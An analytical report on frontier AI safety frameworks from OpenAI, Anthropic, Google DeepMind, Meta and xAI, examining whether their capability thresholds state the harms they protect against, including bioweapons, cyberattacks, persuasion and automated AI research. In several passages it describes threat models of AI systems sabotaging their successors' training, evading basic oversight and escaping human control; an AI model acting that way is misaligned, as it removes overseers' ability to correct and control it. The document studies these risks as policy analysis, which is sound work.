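# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks state what their thresholds are meant to protect

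## What the frameworks are, and how to tell a purpose from a procedure

A frontier safety framework is a document an AI developer publishes to explain how it will assess and limit the most serious risks of its most capable models. Those risks include help with building a biological weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that automate AI research at the level of a human expert. Typically the developer describes a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, tests whether its models have reached it, and commits to stronger protections once one does.

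Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other nine are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, the latest numbered 3.4. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five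 leading developers published fuller ones as American and European legal deadlines approached.

A company could follow a safety framework to the letter even if nobody had written down which harm its thresholds are meant to prevent. "If the model passes test T, apply protections P", for example, is a complete instruction without a stated purpose. Procedure and purpose have been separate questions since the first frameworks.

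### The if-then form

METR, then called ARC Evals, publicly proposed this kind of framework in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It had already been consulting with several parties on the idea, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first such policy, had taken effect a week earlier.

METR explained the idea with bioweapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today and perhaps cause a pandemic. A future language model might make that expertise widely available by guiding would-be terrorists through the laboratory work in detail. If a model can do this, its developer has to ensure that users cannot get such help from it, and that nobody can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without the restrictions. If the developer cannot restrict users in this way, it should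 not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough.

From this METR drew five components of a good policy:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue
- the protections needed to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation procedures
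- a planned response if protections lag behind, including a pause
- accountability

A statement of the particular harm is not a component of its own, although METR's example starts from one.

The label came a month later, when *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged the major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that these commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same conditional. Those who think a dangerous ability is imminent can expect protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect little beyond some testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks.

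### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty as having done so by December 2025. Six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

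In the central paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024, archive copy), the signatories committed to setting out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also committed to explaining how they chose the thresholds and giving specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

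So the signatories must give readers the reasons for their rules as well as the rules themselves. They did not define "severe" or "intolerable" in Seoul. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

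The commitments let a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors. A developer that exceeds a risk threshold can get back under it by adding protections, but protections don't bring a model back under a capability threshold. A model that could guide a novice to a pathogen still has that ability when a filter blocks the request. If the thresholds are levels of capability, a promise to keep the remaining risk "below the thresholds" is therefore hard to interpret until the developer also states how much risk it will accept.

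Most companies have nevertheless chosen capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve frameworks. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the reasons. A risk threshold, which limits the probability and size of a harm, is the most directly tied to what happens to people. Aviation regulators can set one, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for frontier AI. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation. Capability falls between the two. The Forum concedes that it too is "an indirect proxy for risk", so anyone who relies on a capability threshold needs to know which risk it stands for.

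### A mark on a dam

Suppose a dam has a red line on its wall and a notice beside it with an instruction to open the gates when the water reaches the line. A new keeper can follow the notice on the first day without knowing why the line is at forty metres rather than forty-two. The line's only purpose is to protect a town in the valley below. Water above forty-two metres would pour over the top and wash the embankment away, and in a bad storm the lake can rise two metres before the open gates begin to bring it down.

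Most of the frameworks' terms have a counterpart in the flood example. The threat model corresponds to the account of how heavy rain ends in a flooded town. For AI, it describes how a particular actor, or an AI system acting on its own, could use a capability to cause a particular harm. The red line corresponds to the capability threshold, the described level of ability that triggers further duties. The gates and the town's siren are safeguards. AI safeguards, which many companies call "mitigations", include training a model to refuse requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access and protecting the weights.

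A dam's gates can jam, and a storm can be worse than any on record. Residual risk is the chance of a flood after all precautions have been taken. Risk tolerance is how much of that risk the dam's owner, or the town, will accept.

Finally, the engineers might write out their whole argument, with measurements, for why the people in the valley below the dam are safe enough. That document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In AI, safety cases are still mostly an ambition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

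### Four questions to put to a threshold

The dam also suggests what to look for in a framework. A reader who wants to know whether a threshold comes with its purpose can ask:

1. Which harm is the threshold there to prevent, and how large does the harm have to be?
2. How would the capability lead to that harm?
3. Do the safeguards have to prevent the harm, or do they only have to be in place?
4. How much risk may remain afterwards?

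Karnofsky's primer contains a sample commitment that is a convenient test case because it belongs to no company. It is triggered when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky says the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might be anything over 10 percent.

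Karnofsky clearly identifies the harm as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, with chemical and biological weapons as the main worry. He deliberately leaves open what counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point. In an appendix, he explains how a model's capability could lead to the harm. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still both have it and want to use it, so a model that could stand in for the expert would greatly multiply the number of people able to attack. Karnofsky adds that the risk also depends on conditions outside the model, since strict enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might stop a novice even with expert advice.

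The commitment also states what the safeguards must achieve. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined actor "would reliably fail" to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The commitment describes the acceptable remaining risk in words but gives no number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an AI safety case in which risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The figure is purely illustrative, but it shows what a full answer to the fourth question would look like.

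### Outcomes and procedures

The question about safeguards turns on a difference in drafting that is easy to miss. Here are two invented clauses about the same model.

> Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the developer will commission two weeks of testing by outside experts and publish a summary of the results.

> The developer will release a model that has reached the threshold only if a determined novice with access to it would still fail to get the help needed to make a biological weapon.

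The clause about testing is a procedural requirement, since the developer must take a step whatever the result. The clause about the novice is an outcome standard because it specifies a result and leaves the means open. If the outside experts got past every protection, the testing clause would still allow the developer to release the model after publishing a summary reporting this, but the novice clause would not.

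In practice, the two standards will often lead to the same activity. Nobody can observe every determined novice, so a developer bound by the outcome standard would still have to run tests, quite possibly the same two weeks of them. But a bad result would then be evidence that the developer had not met the standard.

Procedural requirements have advantages. An outsider can far more easily check whether the two weeks of testing took place than whether a novice would fail. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) adds that procedural commitments, such as monitoring compliance and keeping outsiders informed of test results, help keep a framework a priority inside the company.

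An outcome standard doesn't always state its purpose either. "The developer will prevent criminal groups from stealing the weights" specifies a result but not why it matters. Karnofsky explains that anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer who posted the weights online for free would comply with the standard as written, since nobody stole them, but stating the reason would make it obvious that this defeats the standard's purpose.

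### When something happens that the text did not foresee

Cases like that are the main reason it matters whether a framework states the purpose of its thresholds. The UK government recognised the problem early, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of possible practices published just before its AI summit. It suggested that developers define thresholds by the outcomes that would breach them, link those outcomes to dangerous capabilities, and then choose observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. It also expected gaps between a threshold's purpose and the tests used as a proxy for it, and wanted developers to keep narrowing them, but nobody outside the company can measure those gaps if the framework states only the tests.

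Suppose a threshold covers a model that can, by itself, guide a novice to a pandemic pathogen. Evaluators find that the model cannot do this alone but can when the novice also uses a specialised biology program from another company, a kind of combination the UK government had flagged. The model has not crossed the threshold as written. But the threshold is meant to keep such pathogens away from novices, so the developer needs its safeguards now. The reverse can also happen. Karnofsky notes that a model may pass a test because it has memorised similar tasks, in which case it may have met the threshold as written without being able to help anybody.

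A serious objection to reading a rule by its purpose is that it takes judgment, and the judge will usually be a company with a product to sell. Deciding in advance is valuable largely because it leaves less to argue about later. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, a former researcher at a frontier lab described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant, discussing the risk of AI systems rapidly improving AI, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Both points seem right, and they count against replacing fixed triggers with statements of purpose, but not against writing the purpose next to the trigger.

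Buhl and colleagues recount that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and some engineers think they create false confidence. Under the standard that Buhl and colleagues derive for AI, a developer has to show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework, by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

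## The harms that company frameworks name

Companies differ widely in how they describe the harm their frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI gives numbers, Anthropic deliberately gives none, and Google uses two grades of harm without defining either.

### How large the harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm, in a footnote on its first page, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere and set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says a revision is coming, but *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still judging its new model, Astra, by this framework in September 2026.

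The original version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), used the same dollar figure but described the human harm more vaguely, as the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI called this catastrophic risk and said it included existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The new wording is easier to apply because people can use evidence to argue about whether an attack would kill thousands, while no evidence could settle whether 300 people count as "many". The new footnote no longer mentions existential risk. Its threshold of thousands still covers human extinction, but the definition doesn't distinguish extinction from an attack on one city.

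Anthropic's policy 3.4 uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it means the term in its plain sense, not as any statute defines it. A footnote in the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons describes them as capable of causing events comparable to Covid-19 or worse. By the estimate that Karnofsky used, that means at least seven million deaths, several thousand times the lowest toll that OpenAI's "thousands" could mean. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so a reader can't tell whether a nerve agent attack that killed 3,000 people would qualify.

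Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At a Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in April 2026, the harm would be "significant but not severe". The new version's glossary defines more than twenty terms, but not "severe" or "significant", and Google gives no figures for either. Two careful people could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about which kind of threshold it has reached.

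Meta's framework is about as general. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework's April 2026 update.

xAI began with a number of its own. In a risk management framework from August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on requests that carried a non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. By December, xAI (2025) was describing its subject as "significant risks", including but not limited to catastrophic risk as California law defines it. In the version that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) again set out to mitigate "significant risks". Not every company starts from catastrophe, either. METR observes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific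 to particular domains.

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements and which sets a much lower bar.

| Document | How large the harm has to be | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
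| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, in one incident | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| Google, version 3.1 | "Severe" or "significant", both undefined | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
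| Meta, version 2 | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| xAI, December 2025 | "Significant risks", including catastrophic risk as California defines it | Malicious use; loss of control |

### Lives, money, control and power

Mass death from chemical or biological weapons is the concern these companies most clearly share. They differ more over financial damage. If OpenAI's "thousands" of people killed or gravely injured means at least 2,000, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage means at least $200 billion, its figures come to about $100 million per person. xAI's figures from August 2025 come to $10 million per death. Neither company presents its figures as an exchange rate, but the difference matters for cyberattacks, which tend to cause financial damage rather than deaths. If terrorists used an AI model to shut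 down a country's ports for a month, causing $60 billion in damage but no deaths, the damage would be far above xAI's old figure of $1 billion but below OpenAI's $200 billion.

Loss of human control over AI is harder to fit into a definition of harm based on deaths and dollars. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. It warns that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its staff can identify and contain them, and that people could lose control of the system. It gives no estimate of deaths or costs for this category. Google is worried that models able to do AI research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general, which would open several routes to severe harm. Anthropic describes AI systems that could commit sabotage inside an AI company, for instance by manipulating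 how their successors are trained, and so make a later global catastrophe more likely.

In each of these cases, the company protects human control mainly because of what could happen without it. That reason is sensible, but the eventual harm is several steps away, and the company has to argue for each step. Google comes closest to treating control as worth protecting in its own right. One of its Tracked Capability Levels applies when a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

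Of these three companies, only Anthropic names the distribution of power between states. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power", with energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. A country could use AI to gain a decisive military lead without killing anyone, which would not count as a harm under OpenAI's definition but could under Anthropic's looser one. But Anthropic doesn't explain which balance is worth preserving, and a sudden lead for either America or China over the other would disrupt the current one. For now, Anthropic plans to test only for automated AI research, because it is easier to assess than the other fields and probably suits AI's current strengths.

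### What falls outside

Meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm is one of five conditions a risk must satisfy before the company tracks it and sets thresholds for it. There must also be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the capability. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. Its effects must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as one source for these conditions.

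The conditions about novelty and speed exclude many harms. If AI-written scams took $300 billion from households over ten years, the total would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But criminals were running large frauds long before 2021, and the losses would build up slowly enough for banks and police to respond along the way. OpenAI could reasonably leave such a harm to its other policies.

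Unlike the others, the condition about testing doesn't depend on how bad a harm is. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it tracks to its "Research Categories", which it studies further without setting thresholds. One reason it gave was that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material, specialised equipment and a lot of expertise, so an AI model removes only some of the obstacles. Another was that much of the necessary information is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the problem on its own. The first is a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, while the second only makes it hard for OpenAI to know how much to worry. Google's framework still includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although its two thresholds, for severe and significant harm, each cover the whole group.

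Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all cover. The policy does not explain the omission, though a definition that begins with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems would leave out most cyberattacks.

A company can still address a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI points to the rest of its safety work. But the framework makes no if-then commitment for that risk, so it sets no level of capability in that area at which it requires stronger safeguards or forbids release.

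### The argument over persuasion

Persuasion lost its thresholds in this way. In 2023 OpenAI tracked it as one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and gave it four levels. At the low level, a model's output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and at the medium level it could match an ordinary newspaper opinion piece. At the high level, the model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At the critical level, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon "for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets, and interfering with democracy".

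Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower in every category. OpenAI could not have deployed a model that could swing elections until it had reduced that risk.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category. Goldman and Kahn's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards and laws for labelling where content comes from. It also said the risks of persuasion don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

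That last reason is weaker than it looks. The damage figure had not changed since 2023, and the human toll had only become more specific. A stolen election has no death toll or price, so a definition based on deaths and dollars would exclude it at almost any level. But AI self-improvement doesn't kill anyone directly either. OpenAI tracks it because of what could follow, and its 2023 text described what could follow from extreme persuasion. Someone who could control a government by persuading its leaders could presumably start a war. If indirect harm counts for self-improvement, OpenAI needs another reason to discount it for persuasion.

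OpenAI has better reasons for handling persuasion differently from bioweapons. Public debate, competing sources and later elections give a society chances to recover from manipulation, so the harm may be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. Tests before release may also reveal little, since the effect of a campaign depends on who runs it, on what scale and against whom. OpenAI can see some of this by monitoring how people use a model after release. These reasons are less convincing for the critical level of persuasion set in 2023, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could also persuade people to reject those remedies.

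Google's framework includes a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm expected to result. Google calls the level exploratory and the research behind it nascent. Like OpenAI, it thinks that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society has defences. OpenAI uses similar considerations to decide whether persuasion belongs in its framework at all, whereas Google uses them to decide how heavily to protect the model's weights, and concludes that very costly security isn't justified.

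Google's approach requires someone to keep checking how manipulative its models are, which is valuable when nobody knows how quickly the ability will grow. Its weakness is that Google doesn't define harm "at severe scale", so nobody outside the company can tell how many changed votes, or what else, would qualify. OpenAI published a definition, so its critics can at least examine whether the exclusion follows from it.

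### Two definitions inside one company

Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that American bills define catastrophe by deaths and monetary damage, while the EU also includes harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. OpenAI therefore lists influence operations and election interference among the risks it assesses, but it has not restored any thresholds for them. It calls its approach exploratory and still expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

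The new document also sets a much lower bar. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI gives this as one example, so its full definition may be wider. The figures closely follow those in California's law, which also counts serious injuries, according to the State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis. OpenAI mentions only deaths in this passage but adopts the legal definition elsewhere in the document.

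The bar in the Preparedness Framework is at least forty times higher than these figures in lives and two hundred times higher in money, yet OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both documents. It acknowledges that the definitions may differ, and explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects OpenAI's own evolving practices and is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. When it announced the second document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

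As the frameworks are written, the lower threshold should often determine whether OpenAI can deploy a model. Suppose OpenAI concludes that a model could help someone carry out an attack that would kill 200 people. That attack falls short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, but it is well above the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

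For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, however, the upper two capability tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the two thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. This is odd, because a company that wants to prevent attacks with 50 victims would normally have to act at a lower level of capability than one concerned only with attacks on thousands. Perhaps the original thresholds were already low enough for both purposes. The lower of the two biological thresholds, for example, covers novices making known weapons, and such an attack might well kill dozens rather than thousands. In that case, the figure of thousands doesn't describe everything the threshold protects against. Or OpenAI may have copied the thresholds into the new document without asking whether they suited the lower figure. OpenAI doesn't say which explanation is right, but either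 way, at least one of the two figures seems to have had little influence on where the thresholds were set.

The documents also apply at different stages. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released. In some cases it also covers models used internally, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the higher of that framework's two thresholds. So OpenAI has promised to guard against a wider range of harms from its released models than from unreleased ones. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, while its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework. If the two conflict, staff will probably feel more pressure to follow the one that regulators can enforce.

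Anthropic makes a similar division. It addresses laws that define catastrophic risk with specific numbers, such as California's, in a separate compliance document, because it wants its own policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) also recommended a definition in line with California's for future legislation. These positions are consistent because a court needs a number to decide whether a company broke the law, while a company preparing for the worst case may not want to spread its effort over every incident with just over 50 victims. But the Responsible Scaling Policy alone gives an incomplete account of the harms that Anthropic has a duty to prevent.

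A company can also put both levels of harm into one document. xAI did so in December 2025 by including California's definition in a broader category. Google goes further by setting separate thresholds for significant and severe harm and specifying the precautions for each, with a safety case required only for models that reach the severe level. To use this arrangement for both a legal standard and a voluntary one, Google would still have to decide where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

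## How a threshold is derived from a harm

A company that knows which harms it wants to prevent still has to decide how capable a model must be before stricter rules apply. It has to work out who could cause the harm and how, which model ability would enable them to do it, and which test would reveal that ability. If it gets any of these wrong, a model could help cause the harm while staying below the threshold, or cross the threshold without being dangerous.

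### Starting from the outcome

In its framework of early 2025, Meta first listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, then described threat scenarios that could produce each one. It reserved its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Every threshold was therefore meant to prevent a listed outcome, but an outcome missing from the list would have no threshold.

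OpenAI built on Meta's approach of working from a harm to a test. It uses five conditions to decide which capabilities to track. The harm has to be severe, plausible, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI has to be able to test for the capability that could cause it.

The requirement that a harm be net new does the most to determine where a threshold goes, because it isolates what the model adds. A model with an expert's knowledge adds little to a state weapons laboratory, which already has experts, but it could make a large difference to a science graduate working alone. The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable explains why a company should act on a capability at all. If people could repair the damage afterwards, the company could wait for the first signs of trouble.

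The chain from harm to threshold breaks most easily at measurement. OpenAI wants tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". But it puts biological and chemical weapons in one category. Because biological weapons could do more damage, it concentrates on biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. These tests might therefore miss a model that is strong in chemistry but weak in biology.

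OpenAI lists each threshold in a table beside an "associated risk of severe harm". A capability meets a High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing means, and a Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of means with no ready precedent.

| Threshold | What the model can do | The risk OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Help novices create known threats | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapon |
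| Biological and chemical, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human involvement | Millions of deaths and serious disruption of public life |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | An upset in the balance between attack and defence |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and run new kinds of attack by itself | Catastrophe from a single actor who hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |
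| Self-improvement, High | Have the effect of a capable research assistant for every OpenAI researcher | A sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | New capabilities and risks that emerge too fast for current oversight |

Only one of the six risk descriptions includes a death toll. For the others, readers have to work out how the risk would reach thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. This isn't hard for terrorist attacks with biological weapons, but it is harder for the High cyber threshold, because an upset balance between attackers and defenders could mean a year of high insurance claims or the collapse of a country's payment system. The High threshold for self-improvement has no stated harm.

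As written, Google's rule is stricter. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause that harm. If a path to disaster requires a model to plan, write software and deceive people, a model that can only plan and write software can't complete it. Google therefore treats a model that has reached none of its levels as an acceptable risk. But this reasoning covers only the paths Google foresaw, and it fails if someone can get the missing ability elsewhere.

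Google also defines its levels partly by harm. Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so an evaluator who takes the wording literally has to estimate how many attacks would happen and how bad they would be. Companies adopted capability thresholds largely to avoid making such estimates. In practice, Google uses "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" some distance below the level, but it doesn't say in the framework what result would trigger an alert. Google thus states the harm but leaves the capability vague, while OpenAI is often more specific about the capability than about the harm.

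### The biological threshold, step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that help people with modest scientific training make known kinds of weapons. OpenAI's covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's covers models that can "significantly help" people with modest training make or obtain the weapons and deploy them.

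The harm is a mass-casualty attack. Anthropic's threshold accounts for the size of the attack by covering only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's threshold covers any known threat, and the associated risk is more frequent attacks by non-state terrorists. OpenAI doesn't define the "known reference-class threats" its threshold refers to, so it is unclear how severe those attacks would be.

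The actor is someone who might want to carry out such an attack but currently couldn't. OpenAI's novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic describes the actor's background by giving an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example, and includes groups as well as individuals. A civil engineer would fit Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's. Neither company says how much money or time the actor has, although both strongly affect whether a model's help would be enough.

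The person lacks an expert's knowledge, especially the kind that helps when laboratory work goes wrong. OpenAI's description of the category mentions both expert knowledge and help in the laboratory. Anthropic is clearest about the obstacle in a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, where it calls scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" and imagines a model replacing one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It doesn't name the barrier for existing weapons, but it should, because that threshold makes sense only if people are held back by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of access to materials.

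OpenAI measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If it instead compared each model with its predecessor, ten models in a row could each help novices slightly more than the last without any crossing the threshold, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than anything available in 2021. Anthropic gives no comparison year for existing weapons, but for new ones it compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

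### What the tests can and cannot show

OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a weapon. They measure whether the model can provide critical information, including help with laboratory problems, and whether it can operate relevant tools itself. The evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI runs automated tests first and chooses in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. It can follow these tests with slower studies, including expert probing and laboratory work.

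A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes a test that more closely resembles the threat. Novices simulate a core part of the process, some with a model's help and some without, and evaluators compare how often the two groups succeed. The difference directly measures the "counterfactual assistance" in OpenAI's threshold, at least for the simulated part of the process.

Evaluators have to look at the whole attack because a study of one stage does not measure how much a model raises the overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, and a novice has a 20 percent chance of getting through each one. The chance of getting through all five is about 1 in 3,000. A model that doubles the novice's chance at one stage doubles the overall chance, to about 1 in 1,500. A model that doubles it at every stage raises the overall chance 32-fold, to about 1 in 100.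 A study of only the stage that both models help with would give the same result for both. These numbers are invented, and real stages are unlikely to be independent.

However, no responsible evaluator can carry out the whole process, and no test of a model can show how many people would attempt an attack. A low score doesn't prove much about safety, because users keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of models. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as showing the least a model can do. A high score is also open to argument, since a model may answer hard written questions without being able to guide a beginner through weeks of failed experiments. For these reasons, OpenAI leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. In this case, it is fairly easy to follow how the threshold is derived from the harm, and most of the uncertainty is about whether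 the tests show that a model has reached the threshold.

### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Thresholds for AI research are hard to connect to a harm. OpenAI's High threshold applies when a model's effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how they worked in 2024. Such an assistant would not itself threaten anyone. OpenAI explains that it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time it reaches the Critical threshold, and should have made significant progress on them by the High threshold.

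The High threshold is therefore meant to leave time to prepare before models reach Critical. That is a reasonable purpose, but the threshold is in the right place only if the time between High and Critical is long enough to finish preparing. OpenAI doesn't estimate that time, and good AI research assistants would tend to shorten it.

A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI gives two signs of this. One is an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists. The other is that, for several months, a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the new pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the old one. It calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations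 of models before it could confirm by this sign that it had crossed the threshold.

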